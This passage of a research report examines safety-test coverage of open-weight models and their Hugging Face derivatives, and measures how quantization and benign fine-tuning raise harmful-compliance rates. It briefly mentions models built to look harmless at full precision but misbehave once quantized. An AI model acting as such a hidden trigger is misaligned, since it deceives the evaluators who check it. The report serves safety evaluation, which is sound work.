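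Hardly any of this evidence covers private companies, which may run fine-tunes they have never uploaded anywhere. Researchers could survey them, but the accuracy of the answers would depend on whether the respondents knew where their model came from.

### How much of the tail people use

Sceptics can object that untested derivatives hardly matter, because nearly all downloads go to a few popular models. The August figures seem to support them, with 1.5% of repositories accounting for 99.2% of downloads and the other 2.9 million sharing 0.8%.

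That percentage depends on how much of the traffic is automated. Suppose that software made 95 of every 100 requests, all for models in the top 1.5%. People would have made the other five, including the 0.8 that went to the tail, so the tail would account for 16% of what people downloaded. The proportion of automated requests is unknown, but the embedding model with 7 million downloads a day suggests that it is high.

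The stricter count by Longpre and colleagues gives less popular models a much larger share of downloads. The 2,875 most popular models account for 49.6% of downloads, and all models with at least 200 downloads account for 97.6%. The 48% difference comes from some 848,000 models that average roughly a thousand downloads each. These include official releases and image models as well as derivatives of language models, so 48% is not the share of downloads that go to untested chat models. Still, testing only the few thousand most popular models would leave about half of all downloads uncovered.

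The tail also contains very different things, and the objection has to be judged separately for each.

**Heavily used repackagings.** Many quantized copies look unimportant individually but together account for a large share of downloads. According to The AI Wire, Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models. Quantized copies make up just 7% of the declared derivatives of Qwen models in the dataset *hf derivatives monthly*, compared with 70% for adapters. But repackagers' files account for more than a fifth of recent downloads, so it is wrong to dismiss them as unimportant. There is less to test than the number of files suggests, because many are copies of the same few flagship models. If quantization turns out to preserve a parent model's safety results, those results cover most of this group. Testers must still separate out the repackaged copies of fine-tunes, which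 are on the same accounts under similar names.

The evidence is thinnest for **moderately used fine-tunes**. LoRA-style models had 8.8% of downloads in the 2025 sample, but this includes the many adapters that give image generators a particular style. Merges had 1.3%. Both shares come from models popular enough to reach a weekly top 200, so they are weak evidence about a fine-tune with 3,000 downloads. Such a fine-tune may also have far more users than its own page suggests, because people who want to run it on a laptop will download a quantized copy from another account. Anyone inclined to dismiss a fine-tune as unused should first add up the copies, as in the last column of the table above. The evidence doesn't settle the objection for this group, where a parent model's test results are also least likely to hold.

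**Nearly unused uploads.** About a million of the models in the logs had fewer than 200 downloads by August 2025. Together they had 2.4% of all downloads, an average of around 50 each, and some of those came from the models' makers or from programs that index the site. The sceptics are right about most of these models, and testing them one by one would waste effort.

A low lifetime count can still be misleading for a new model. The site gained about 530,000 repositories in the first seven months of 2026, and a model uploaded last week may have 150 downloads now and eventually reach 50,000. For recent uploads, the 30-day count is a better guide than the lifetime total. A tester who checks it every week or two can move a fast-growing model out of this group while people are still downloading it.

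## Finding out which models have been tested

Download counts show which models people use. To calculate coverage, a researcher also needs to know which of those models have been tested. Test results are scattered across developers' reports, research papers, leaderboards and model cards, often under names that differ from those on Hugging Face.

### Mapping the tests

The researcher first writes down a rule for which papers and reports to include. One possible rule is to include every 2026 paper at five named conferences that reports a harmful compliance rate for an open-weight model. The rule should select papers by the kind of test rather than the kind of model, because a search for "Llama safety" will mostly find tests of Llama, regardless of which other models people have tested.

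The next step is to record every model tested in each document, preferably from the results table, since abstracts and set-up sections can be incomplete. Each record should include the model's name as printed, its size and version, the number of bits, and its hub address if the paper gives one. It should also include the system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before the user's message), because a prompt that tells a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. The record should also give the model's role, because a text search for "Llama" also finds models that only graded the replies.

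The researcher then matches each name to a hub entry. This can be difficult because "Llama-3-8B" in a paper may mean either the pre-trained version or the chat version. If the paper's code is public, it often gives the model's exact address. If the match is still uncertain, it is better to mark it as probable or ambiguous than to guess.

Finally, the models are sorted by who made them, into official releases, derivatives that other people have published, and derivatives that researchers made for their own experiments. Testing a model in the third group can show what fine-tuning does to safety, but the model may never have been on a hub, and few people will have run it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes a method for restoring refusals in fine-tuned models and notes that the developers of two earlier methods had evaluated them on fine-tunes made under their own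 control. Counting those experiments as tests of public derivatives would overstate how much testing public derivatives have had.

### A survey that admits only official releases

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of this kind, shows how a selection rule limits what a survey can show. It examined 186 reports that developers published with a model's release and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. Each was scored from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour behind data and moderation. Sensitive content, which includes hate speech and violence, is the closest of these to the harmful-request tests that matter here.

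The researchers collected candidate models from leaderboards, transparency indexes and similar lists, then kept only official releases. These included developers' own chat versions, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, but not models fine-tuned for a particular use. Hobbyists' fine-tunes were therefore excluded, even if many people had tested them. This suits a study of what developers disclose about general-purpose models, but it means the data can't show whether anyone tests third-party derivatives.

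The survey shows that scrutiny is uneven even among official releases. Half of the release reports, 93 of 186, had no evaluation of sensitive content. Outside evaluators filled some of the gaps. Alibaba's own reports averaged only 0.4 out of 3 for sensitive content, but Reuel and colleagues recorded 134 third-party evaluations of its models. Google's models had 127, including tests of the closed Gemini models, while those of the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had one each. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to popularity. They acknowledge that their selection also favoured well-known models, but think the pattern is too clear for that to explain all of it.

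Anyone reusing these data to calculate safety coverage would have to adjust them. Reuel and colleagues counted all sizes of a model released together as one release, so Llama 3 in three sizes counts once, but each size has different weights and needs its own entry. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from third parties, which leaves out a lot of recent work. They excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute because these covered other subjects, such as biological weapons.

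A researcher could still start with the 248 later sources and record the models that the survey's rule left out. Having a second person repeat part of the work is also worthwhile. Two of the survey's annotators independently scored the same 390 items and agreed on 333 (85%).

### An audit with four third-party derivatives

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) is an audit with no rule excluding derivatives, and it includes some. Al Hasan and Biswas used four benchmarks to measure harmful compliance and over-refusal in what they describe as 21 open-weight models. Their results table has 22 models, two of which, Gemma and Falcon, are missing from the list in the set-up section.

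The paper doesn't give the models' hub addresses or name their parent models. The sorting below is based on what is generally known about models with these names, so it should be checked against the hub pages before anyone relies on it.

| Group | Models in the results | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Official releases that the developer pre-trained | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Qwen 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, 32B and 72B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Yi 1.5 34B, Baichuan 2 7B, Teuken 7B | 15 |
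| Official releases made from another developer's model | DeepSeek-R1 7B and 32B (from Qwen) | 2 |
| Official release of uncertain origin | Jais 7B | 1 |
| Third-party derivatives | Airavata 7B (from Llama 2), Bllossom 8B (from Llama 3), Rakuten 7B (from Mistral), Silma 9B (from Gemma) | 4 |

By this sorting, 18 of the 22 models are official releases. The two DeepSeek models are both official and derivative, because DeepSeek made them by training Qwen models on the output of its much larger R1. The classification of Jais is uncertain because G42's series includes both models trained from scratch and adaptations of Llama 2.

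Al Hasan and Biswas included the four third-party derivatives to represent India, Korea, Japan and the Middle East, but did not discuss them as derivatives. A literature search for "derivative" or "fine-tune" could miss this paper, which is a good reason to record models by name. All four come from companies or research groups, so their inclusion is little evidence that anyone tests hobbyists' models.

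They do show why the distinction matters. In one benchmark, Silma carried out about 15% of the harmful requests, while Gemma 2 9B carried out none. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that a single model can be reasonably representative of its family's safety behaviour, but they base this on successive official releases of Llama and Qwen, so it would be a mistake to extend it to models that other people have trained further.

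### Why researchers choose the same models

Studies of a model's internals tend to cover fewer models than benchmark studies do. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) examines how safety behaviour depends on the language of a request. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all of which are also in the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas. They describe how each developer trained its model but do not explain why they picked these three, though there were probably practical reasons.

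One reason to test official releases is that researchers can compare new results with earlier work on the same model. A surprising result on a little-known fine-tune might come from the new method or from some peculiarity of the model, and readers have no earlier work to help them decide which. An official release is also less likely to disappear from the hub before someone tries to repeat the experiment.

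Hardware matters too. At 16 bits per weight, these models take up about 15 to 19 gigabytes, so each fits on a single research graphics card with memory left for the measurements. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 gigabytes and usually several cards.

The third reason is that some models already have research tools made for them. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features. A researcher can look for features that are active before harmful replies, or for one language, and switch them off to see what changes. Each autoencoder works on one layer of one model. For Gemma, the researchers could use Gemma Scope, a public set covering all 42 layers. They trained their own for the other two models, 32 for Llama and 28 for Qwen.

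Anyone studying a fine-tune of Gemma in the same way would have to check that Gemma Scope still describes it accurately, or train 42 new autoencoders. That work is hard to justify for a derivative with a few thousand users.

These reasons are sensible for each individual study, but when many researchers follow them, the same few models get tested repeatedly. Llama, Qwen and Gemma can't represent open models in general, or even one another. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that safety features and language features overlapped most in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, but remained largely separate throughout Gemma. They tested no third-party derivatives, so their results don't show whether a fine-tune keeps its parent's pattern.

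None of the studies discussed here counts how often safety papers use each model, so they don't support a claim such as "90% of safety papers test only flagship models". A researcher could estimate that share by drawing papers at random from the chosen body of papers and recording the models each one uses, as described above.

The sample needs to be fairly large if tests of derivatives are rare. If a random sample of n papers contains no such tests, the true share of papers with them could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If none of 300 papers tested a third-party derivative, for example, the share could be as high as 1%, or 50 papers in a literature of 5,000. One of those 50 might have tested a hundred derivatives, so the researcher should report the number of different derivatives tested as well as the share of papers that tested any.

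### How old models are when results appear

Published tests also tend to lag behind model releases. For *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) collected 1,845 publications evaluating language models, dated from 2023 to November 2026, and calculated the age of the newest identifiable model in each. The median age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. Of the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97.0% appeared after that successor's release.

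Over the whole period, the newest model in each preprint, which researchers post without waiting for a journal, had a median age of 218 days, compared with about 505 days for journal articles. Peer review explains only part of this difference. Among journal articles with usable records, the newest model was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a further 137 days.

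These figures are only a rough guide to safety testing, because the collection covers general evaluations, many of them medical, and includes closed models. Safety researchers may also publish faster, since they often post preprints. Still, the study by Upadhyaya and Sikdar shows a similar lag. It dates from August 2026, and the newest of its three models, Qwen 2.5, came out in September 2024.

The age of a model in a new paper is also different from the time it waited for its first test, because its developer may have tested it before release and an outsider may have red-teamed it the week it came out. Gabashvili measured how up to date a reader of new papers can expect to be. Old results also keep some value after a successor appears, especially for open-weight models, which people can go on running for years.

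The delay can matter a lot for derivatives, though, because interest in a new model typically lasts only about six weeks. Many makers of fine-tunes will have started before outside researchers had published anything on the parent model. A map of tests is more useful if it records both the model's release date and the date of each result. If a three-month-old model has no published tests, the papers may just not be out yet.

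### Safety information on derivatives' own pages

Papers cover so few derivatives that the next place to look is often the model card. Han and Takahashi searched cards on a large scale while choosing models for their experiments. In January 2026, they collected the fine-tunes and adapters of four small model families from Hugging Face, leaving out merges and quantized copies. They later did the same for two larger models.

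One study found 562 derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B. A keyword filter kept the 388 whose model cards included terms related to fine-tuning or safety, such as "LoRA", "alignment" or "refusal". A language model then read each remaining card and answered four yes-or-no questions, including whether the card explicitly documented any safety-related intent or measures. It answered yes to that question for 41 of the derivatives.

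That is 10.6% of the filtered cards but 7.3% of all the derivatives. The second figure is closer to what a user browsing the hub would find, if the 174 derivatives the filter dropped had no safety information. Most probably had none, but the filter could have missed safety information written in another language or in different words. Reading a few dozen of the dropped cards by hand would give a good estimate of how many had some.

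Results were similar for the other families. Across all four small families, 147 of 2,688 derivatives (5.5%) had safety information. For Llama 3.1 8B, 324 of 3,353 derivatives (9.7%) had it.

Even these low figures overstate how good the documentation is, because a "yes" doesn't mean that anyone tested the model. Han and Takahashi list a safety note for 11 of the 19 third-party derivatives they chose for testing, but five of those notes are about removing or reducing refusals, and another card counts because it recommends human oversight. Two models trained on a dataset of harmful replies have no safety note. Han and Takahashi picked the 19 by hand for variety, so the proportions can't be applied to the whole site, but the examples show that a safety section isn't a reliable sign of a safer model.

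A much larger study found a similar rate by a different method. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a program to extract information into standard fields from the pages of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The program filled the safety-risk assessment field for 9,555 models, or 9.76%.

This sample includes official releases and models that don't generate text. The rate for text-generation models alone works out to 9.4%. It was 26.39% for those whose pages gave both a research paper and a training dataset, and 4.81% for those whose pages gave neither. The group with neither is by far the larger, with 48,623 models, and probably contains most hobbyists' fine-tunes.

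The program found no statement of intended use on any of the 97,940 pages, which can't be right, since model cards commonly include one. It may have missed safety sections as well, in which case 9.76% is too low. The figure could also overstate how many models were themselves tested. Erfan and colleagues found many quantized GGUF copies among the best-documented models, and repackagers often paste the original developer's card into their own, so a safety section on a copy's page may describe a test of the original model.

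*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found a far higher rate, with safety evaluation in about 65 of 100 Hugging Face model cards. Chance can't explain the difference, because if the true rate were 10%, a random sample of 100 cards would almost never contain more than 20 with safety information.

The most likely explanation is that these models were unusually well documented. The researchers say they chose a wide range of model types and sizes, but they don't say they chose them at random. More than 90% of their model cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. That would be very surprising in a random sample, because so many cards on the site are automatically generated.

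Mamirov and colleagues also counted a subject as present even if the card only mentioned it, and they note that safety evaluation was often superficial. Their 65% and the other two studies' figures of 10% or less can therefore all be roughly correct.

| Study | Models or cards | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Takahashi | 562 derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B | Any safety-related intent or measures | 7.3% |
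| Han and Takahashi | 2,688 derivatives of four small models, including Qwen3-1.7B | Same | 5.5% |
| Han and Takahashi | 3,353 derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B | Same | 9.7% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models of all kinds with over 100 downloads | A safety-risk field filled by software | 9.8% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 model cards, probably well documented | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |

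The first three rows are the best guide for a randomly chosen fine-tune. No row gives the share of models whose harmful compliance rate has been measured, and that share must be even lower.

### What would count against near-absence

The evidence so far suggests that third-party derivatives are almost never tested for safety. Several kinds of findings would weaken that conclusion, and some already exist.

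Published tests of named derivatives are the most direct counter-evidence. Han and Takahashi ran their 19 derivatives through 15 public benchmarks, most of them on harmful requests, cyberattacks or over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas tested four more. The 19 are about 0.4% of the 5,300 fine-tunes and adapters in their model families. This is a minimum for the share tested, because other researchers may have tested more. Han and Takahashi write that earlier work rarely covers a varied set of public fine-tunes, but this is their impression from the literature, and they give no count.

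Tests of popular derivatives would matter much more than tests of obscure ones. Han and Takahashi looked for well-documented cards and a mix of training methods, so their 19 may include few of the derivatives that people use most. A researcher could check directly by taking the 100 most downloaded third-party fine-tunes and merges of chat models, including downloads of their quantized copies in the count, and searching for each by name in papers, leaderboards, model cards and user forums. If 40 of the 100 had been through at least an automated safety benchmark, it would be wrong to say that testing is nearly absent among the derivatives people use, even if hundreds of thousands of others had not been tested. The claim would be much stronger than it is now if only two or three had.

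The model cards may report some test results. Han and Takahashi found 483 cards with safety information across all the families they searched, but did not report how many gave a benchmark result. One person could read all 483 in a few days and count the cards that give one.

Unpublished tests are harder to find. A company that builds a product on someone else's fine-tune may well test it first and keep the results to itself. The testing reduces the risk for the company's customers but doesn't help anyone else who downloads the same file. A survey of companies could estimate how common such private testing is.

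Finally, the answer depends on which derivatives need their own safety tests. If developers' safety results still hold for quantized copies of their models, the claim that there are almost no safety tests applies only to fine-tunes, merges and the copies made from them.

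## Checking whether results survive quantization

Developers usually test a model at 16 bits per weight, but most people who run one on a laptop use a smaller quantized copy, often repackaged by a third party. The developer's safety results usually hold for 8-bit copies. At 4 bits, they hold for most copies in the most common format for local use but can fail badly for other copies. Below 3 bits, some copies barely work.

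### How rounding works

A quantization program splits each weight matrix into small groups, often of 32 or 64 weights, and gives each group a scale s, the gap between neighbouring permitted values. It stores each weight w as a whole number:

q = round(w / s)

When the model runs, the software computes s × q. This value differs from w by a rounding error of at most half of s.

Four bits can represent 16 different numbers. A simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and sets s to the group's largest absolute weight divided by 7. In the group below, that weight is 0.070, so s is 0.010.

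| Original weight | w / s | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.070 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.070 | 0 |
| −0.033 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.030 | +0.003 |
| 0.012 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.010 | −0.002 |
| 0.004 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 |

At 8 bits the stored numbers run from −127 to 127, which makes the largest possible error about 18 times smaller than at 4 bits. The file also has to store the scales. A 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 64 weights add half a bit to each weight, so a "4-bit" file with this layout uses 4.5 bits per weight.

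Plain rounding uses only the weights, and the standard conversion tool for MLX files works this way by default. GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit methods common on graphics cards, also use calibration data, a sample of text that the program runs through the model to find which weights affect its output most. GGUF, the usual format for local use, allows either approach. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) explains that a repackager can supply an "importance matrix", a set of statistics from a calibration text, which llama.cpp uses to choose the scales.

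GGUF labels such as Q4_K_M refer to quantization schemes that store some parts of the model with more bits than others. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, found that a copy of Qwen3.6-27B labelled 3-bit used 4.31 bits per weight and one labelled 2-bit used 2.79. Dividing a file's size in bits by the number of parameters gives a more accurate average than the label.

### Why refusals can change when benchmark scores don't

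A language model writes a reply one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose that after a harmful request, the first word of a refusal has a probability of 51% and "Sure" has 49%. A tiny error from quantization can reverse the order, and the rest of the reply will follow from the new first word. The same error would not reverse the order if the refusal's first word had 95%.

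*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured this effect on a model called Clef-flash. Questions on which the original model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the test. They accounted for 90% of the answers that changed in the Q4_K_M copy and all that changed in the 8-bit Q8_0 copy.

Refusal is especially vulnerable to quantization because it depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. The average score on an ordinary benchmark may change little, because the model answers many of the questions confidently and changes on the rest can cancel out.

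Changes in refusal can cancel out too. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three small chat models harmful requests along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to see whether they would continue it. Most replies from the 8-bit copies were worded differently from the originals', and the grade (harmful or not) changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. But the harmful compliance rate moved by at most 1.2 points, which is within chance. A changed reply to one prompt is therefore no evidence that quantization has weakened a model's refusals, so testers have to compare rates over many prompts.

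General quality also can't substitute for a safety test. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared quality and refusal in quantized copies of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, quality fell by less than 2 points or improved, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar mismatch in medicine. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one medical exam better than any other model, but its refusal rate fell the most, by 17.8%.

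### Harmful compliance before and after

In an early study, *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct by four methods and measured how often each copy carried out harmful instructions from the AdvBench set. The original Llama did so 0.3% of the time, compared with 42.4% for its 4-bit AWQ copy.

Those two figures are not comparable because Chen and colleagues measured the 42.4% after changing the sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next token. Changing these settings can itself weaken refusal. With the same settings, the original Llama complied 25.1% of the time, so quantization accounts for about 17 of the 42.4 points. Across six sampling settings, 4-bit quantization raised compliance by 4.5 to 17.3 points for Llama and by 5.7 to 7.5 points for Gemma.

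The 8-bit copies were nearly as bad, with increases of up to 15.9 points for Llama. This is odd, since 8-bit rounding errors are much smaller and later studies mostly found little change at 8 bits. Some other difference between the runs, such as software or prompt format, may have contributed.

The other three methods in *Q-resafe* train the model during or after quantization, so their results reflect the effects of both rounding and fine-tuning. With ten harmless training examples, the 4-bit Llama copies complied 17% to 42% of the time, depending on the method. With ten harmful or manipulative examples, they complied 71% to 85% of the time. The 8-bit results were similar, which suggests that the training caused most of the damage. These results are a poor guide to GGUF or AWQ files, whose makers use calibration text only to choose the rounding.

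*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) found much smaller changes in English. It tested newer versions of Llama and Qwen, as well as Gemma 7B, using AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits and three other methods at 8 bits. The table gives the AWQ results. The first results column is harmful compliance on the HEx-PHI test, and the others are the share of safe replies to harmful requests on MultiJail, a multilingual test.

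| Model | Harmful compliance, English | Safe replies, English | Safe replies, Korean | Safe replies, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 9.3% → 8.7% | 92.9% → 93.7% | 50.9% → 45.3% | 57.1% → 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% → 9.0% | 83.3% → 80.6% | 15.2% → 9.6% | 31.9% → 24.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.7% → 14.0% | 87.1% → 87.7% | 81.3% → 80.2% | 81.4% → 77.6% |

Quantization reduced safe replies in Korean and Arabic for all three models, but in English only for Llama. GPTQ had a larger effect, halving Llama's safe replies in Arabic to 15.3%. The same copy's accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test also fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, so GPTQ probably damaged the model generally. Some of the lost safe replies may have become nonsensical rather than harmful, because Al Hakim and colleagues counted nonsensical replies separately from safe ones.

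At 8 bits, two methods that set some scales while the model runs, FP8 and LLM.int8(), changed harmful compliance on HEx-PHI by at most one point. The third 8-bit method, SmoothQuant, worked for Llama and Qwen but made Gemma produce only nonsense. The automatic graders for the two English harmful-request tests scored this nonsense as 100% harmful, so a tester who sees a sudden jump in harmfulness scores should read some replies before concluding the model has become dangerous.

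*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found a similar problem in Qwen3-1.7B. Quantizing the model to 4 bits with plain rounding raised its compliance with harmful requests from 57% to 78%, but it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 3% to 42%. The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent at 4 bits. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, a difference that could be due to chance with 300 prompts. Its compliance with requests to deceive people rose more clearly, from 42.7% to 53.7%. The AWQ copy of Qwen3-4B complied with fewer harmful requests than the original.

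Both *Q-resafe* and the study by Al Hakim and colleagues propose ways to protect safety during quantization, but ordinary quantized files don't have this protection. Al Hakim and colleagues keep the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and round the rest to 4. In their main tests they kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, for an average of about 11 bits and a larger file than an ordinary 8-bit copy. The protected Llama gave safe replies to 89.1% of the Arabic requests, compared with 31.9% for the original. That may be an improvement, but the original's results no longer describe the copy.

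### Tests of GGUF files

Most safety studies use AWQ, GPTQ or a similar method, and researchers often do the quantizing themselves. Kadadekar also tested GGUF copies and found much smaller changes. Refusal rates, as graded by a language model, changed by at most 2.7 points in any copy from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M. The largest change was 8.2 points for Q3_K_S and 16.4 for Q2_K, compared with 56.8 for AWQ. The baseline for two of the six models was probably an 8-bit file, since the tests appear to include 16-bit versions of only four. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after further safety checks.

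Kaya found no significant shift in Q4_K_M copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 4-bit MLX copies of both models did shift. The MLX copy of Qwen continued a harmful reply 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. The MLX copy of Llama complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past refusals), down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it wasn't safer overall. Bit width doesn't explain the difference between the formats, because another MLX copy of Qwen used 5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_K_M, and still shifted by 4.1 points.

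Kaya made the GGUF files without an importance matrix, so the result may not apply to repackagers' files that use one. Ferrara tested files closer to what people download, using current models and GGUF copies with the kinds of names that repackagers use. Ferrara mainly measured how often a model challenged or declined a stereotype when asked to continue an article that began with one. Copies of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B stayed within 5 points of the originals down to 4.0 measured bits. At 2.8 bits and below, the rate fell by 25 to 54 points, in some cases because the copy repeated the prompt. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.8 and 4.0 bits.

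Ferrara tested only some copies for refusal of harmful requests. Refusal held up in Qwen at 5.2 and 2.8 bits but fell by 5.7 points in Gemma at 2.2 bits. A refusal test alone would therefore have missed most of the damage.

Patodiya tested files as users receive them, but for coding rather than safety. Of 305 files in Ollama's official library, seven (2.3%) solved almost none of the test problems. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit copies of models with at most 4 billion parameters. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original weights using the same recipe and got identical weights, so those five files were not corrupt. Adding an importance matrix raised one model's score from zero to between 76 and 113 of 164 problems, depending on the bit width. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) also found that unusable 2-bit files can reach users without warning. It recommends a short vocabulary test or a perplexity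 check, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. Either will catch a broken file but not a moderate change in refusal.

Calibration can also affect privacy. Kapelinski and Kreutz planted private records in the training data of small models and then quantized the models to 4 bits. When prompted with the records' opening text, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of their main model reproduced none of the records, while the Q4_K_M copy, made without calibration data, reproduced 5.3%.

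### Whether a quantized copy is the same model

There is a reasonable case for treating a quantized copy as the same model, because quantization by itself adds no training data and there is no obvious reason for its errors to favour harmful replies. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) compared nine chat models with their 4-bit AWQ copies. For seven of the nine, attacks succeeded no more often on the copy than on the original. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

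Kaya tested the idea more directly by adding random errors to the weights, as large as the real rounding errors. Refusal in individual versions rose or fell by several points, but the average change was close to zero. Quantization therefore had no general tendency to weaken refusal in these two models.

A user runs one particular quantized file, which has the same rounding errors every time. When Kaya doubled the real errors, the shift in behaviour grew, and reversing their signs reversed the estimated shift. The effect came from the specific pattern of rounding, which depends on the method, the group size and any calibration data. This helps explain why studies of the same model disagree. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B had a refusal rate on harmful requests 22.7 percentage points lower than the original's, while Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant change, though the two studies also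 used different prompts.

Safety test results for the original model are strong evidence about an 8-bit copy but weak evidence about a 2-bit one. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that an evaluation is valid only for the artifact it tested. That is a good rule for labelling results, but too strict for deciding what users can infer from them.

### Where the parent's results hold

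The table gives a working judgement for English requests. It applies only if the test covered the exact model that was quantized, so Google's results for Gemma would not apply to a quantized copy of someone else's Gemma fine-tune.

| Quantized copy | Use of the parent's safety results |
|---|---|
| 8-bit formats and GGUF Q6_K | Rely on them once a quick check shows that the file works |
| GGUF Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M | Rely on them provisionally, allowing for a change of about 3 points |
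| AWQ, GPTQ, MLX and other 4-bit formats | Treat them as a rough guide and test the copy before relying on it |
| Anything below 4 measured bits | Do not rely on them |

The 3-point allowance matters most when the parent's rate is low. If the parent carries out 1% of harmful requests, a copy that carries out 4% is within the allowance but complies four times as often. For a use where that difference is important, even a Q4_K_M copy needs its own test. A copy of a model with fewer than about 2 billion parameters also needs one, because quantization damages small models more easily.

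At 4 bits, testing safety in English is also not enough for other languages. Al Hakim and colleagues found safety losses of up to 7 points in Korean and Arabic even with AWQ, which barely changed the English results. They tested safety in only those two languages besides English, so the size of the loss in others is unknown.

The settings on the user's machine can also matter. Some programs save memory by also quantizing the key-value cache, the model's working record of the conversation so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) tested eleven models and found that this could remove refusals while hardly affecting ordinary text prediction. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with only a 3% rise in perplexity. Safety results from a test run without this setting may therefore not hold for a user who turns it on, even with the same model file.

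These judgements all concern ordinary quantization. Someone can also prepare a model to look harmless at full precision but behave differently once quantized, and *Mind the Gap* demonstrated this for GGUF.

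## Checking whether results survive fine-tuning and merging

Unlike quantization, fine-tuning teaches a model something new, and this can weaken its refusals even if the new data are harmless. A developer who tests only the new skill won't notice that the refusals have weakened.

Qi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions with answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), both models then gave more harmful replies on average. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training, or that the training in helpfulness might have outweighed it.

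### Which harmless data weaken refusal

The effect depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most were LoRA fine-tunes on 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets. They repeated each run three times with different random seeds, then gave every model the same 288 harmful requests.

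The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of the requests, or two of the 288. The table gives the results for its LoRA fine-tunes.

| Training data | Content | Harmful compliance in the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions and answers | 34.4%, 47.2%, 59.0% |
| Dolly | General instructions and answers | 34.0%, 44.1%, 57.6% |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions and answers | 35.8%, 38.2%, 42.7% |
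| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.3% |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 1.0%, 1.0%, 1.4% |

Most of the other models followed the same pattern. Harmful compliance rose in all 63 LoRA fine-tunes on the three instruction datasets, and by at least 10 points in 54 of them. These counts leave out one mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. In the worst case, fine-tuning on Code-Alpaca raised Ministral-8B's compliance from 24.3% to 91.7%. Fine-tuning on mathematics and medical exam questions changed most models' compliance by only a few points, but GSM8K raised OLMo-2-13B's by 23 to 35 points.

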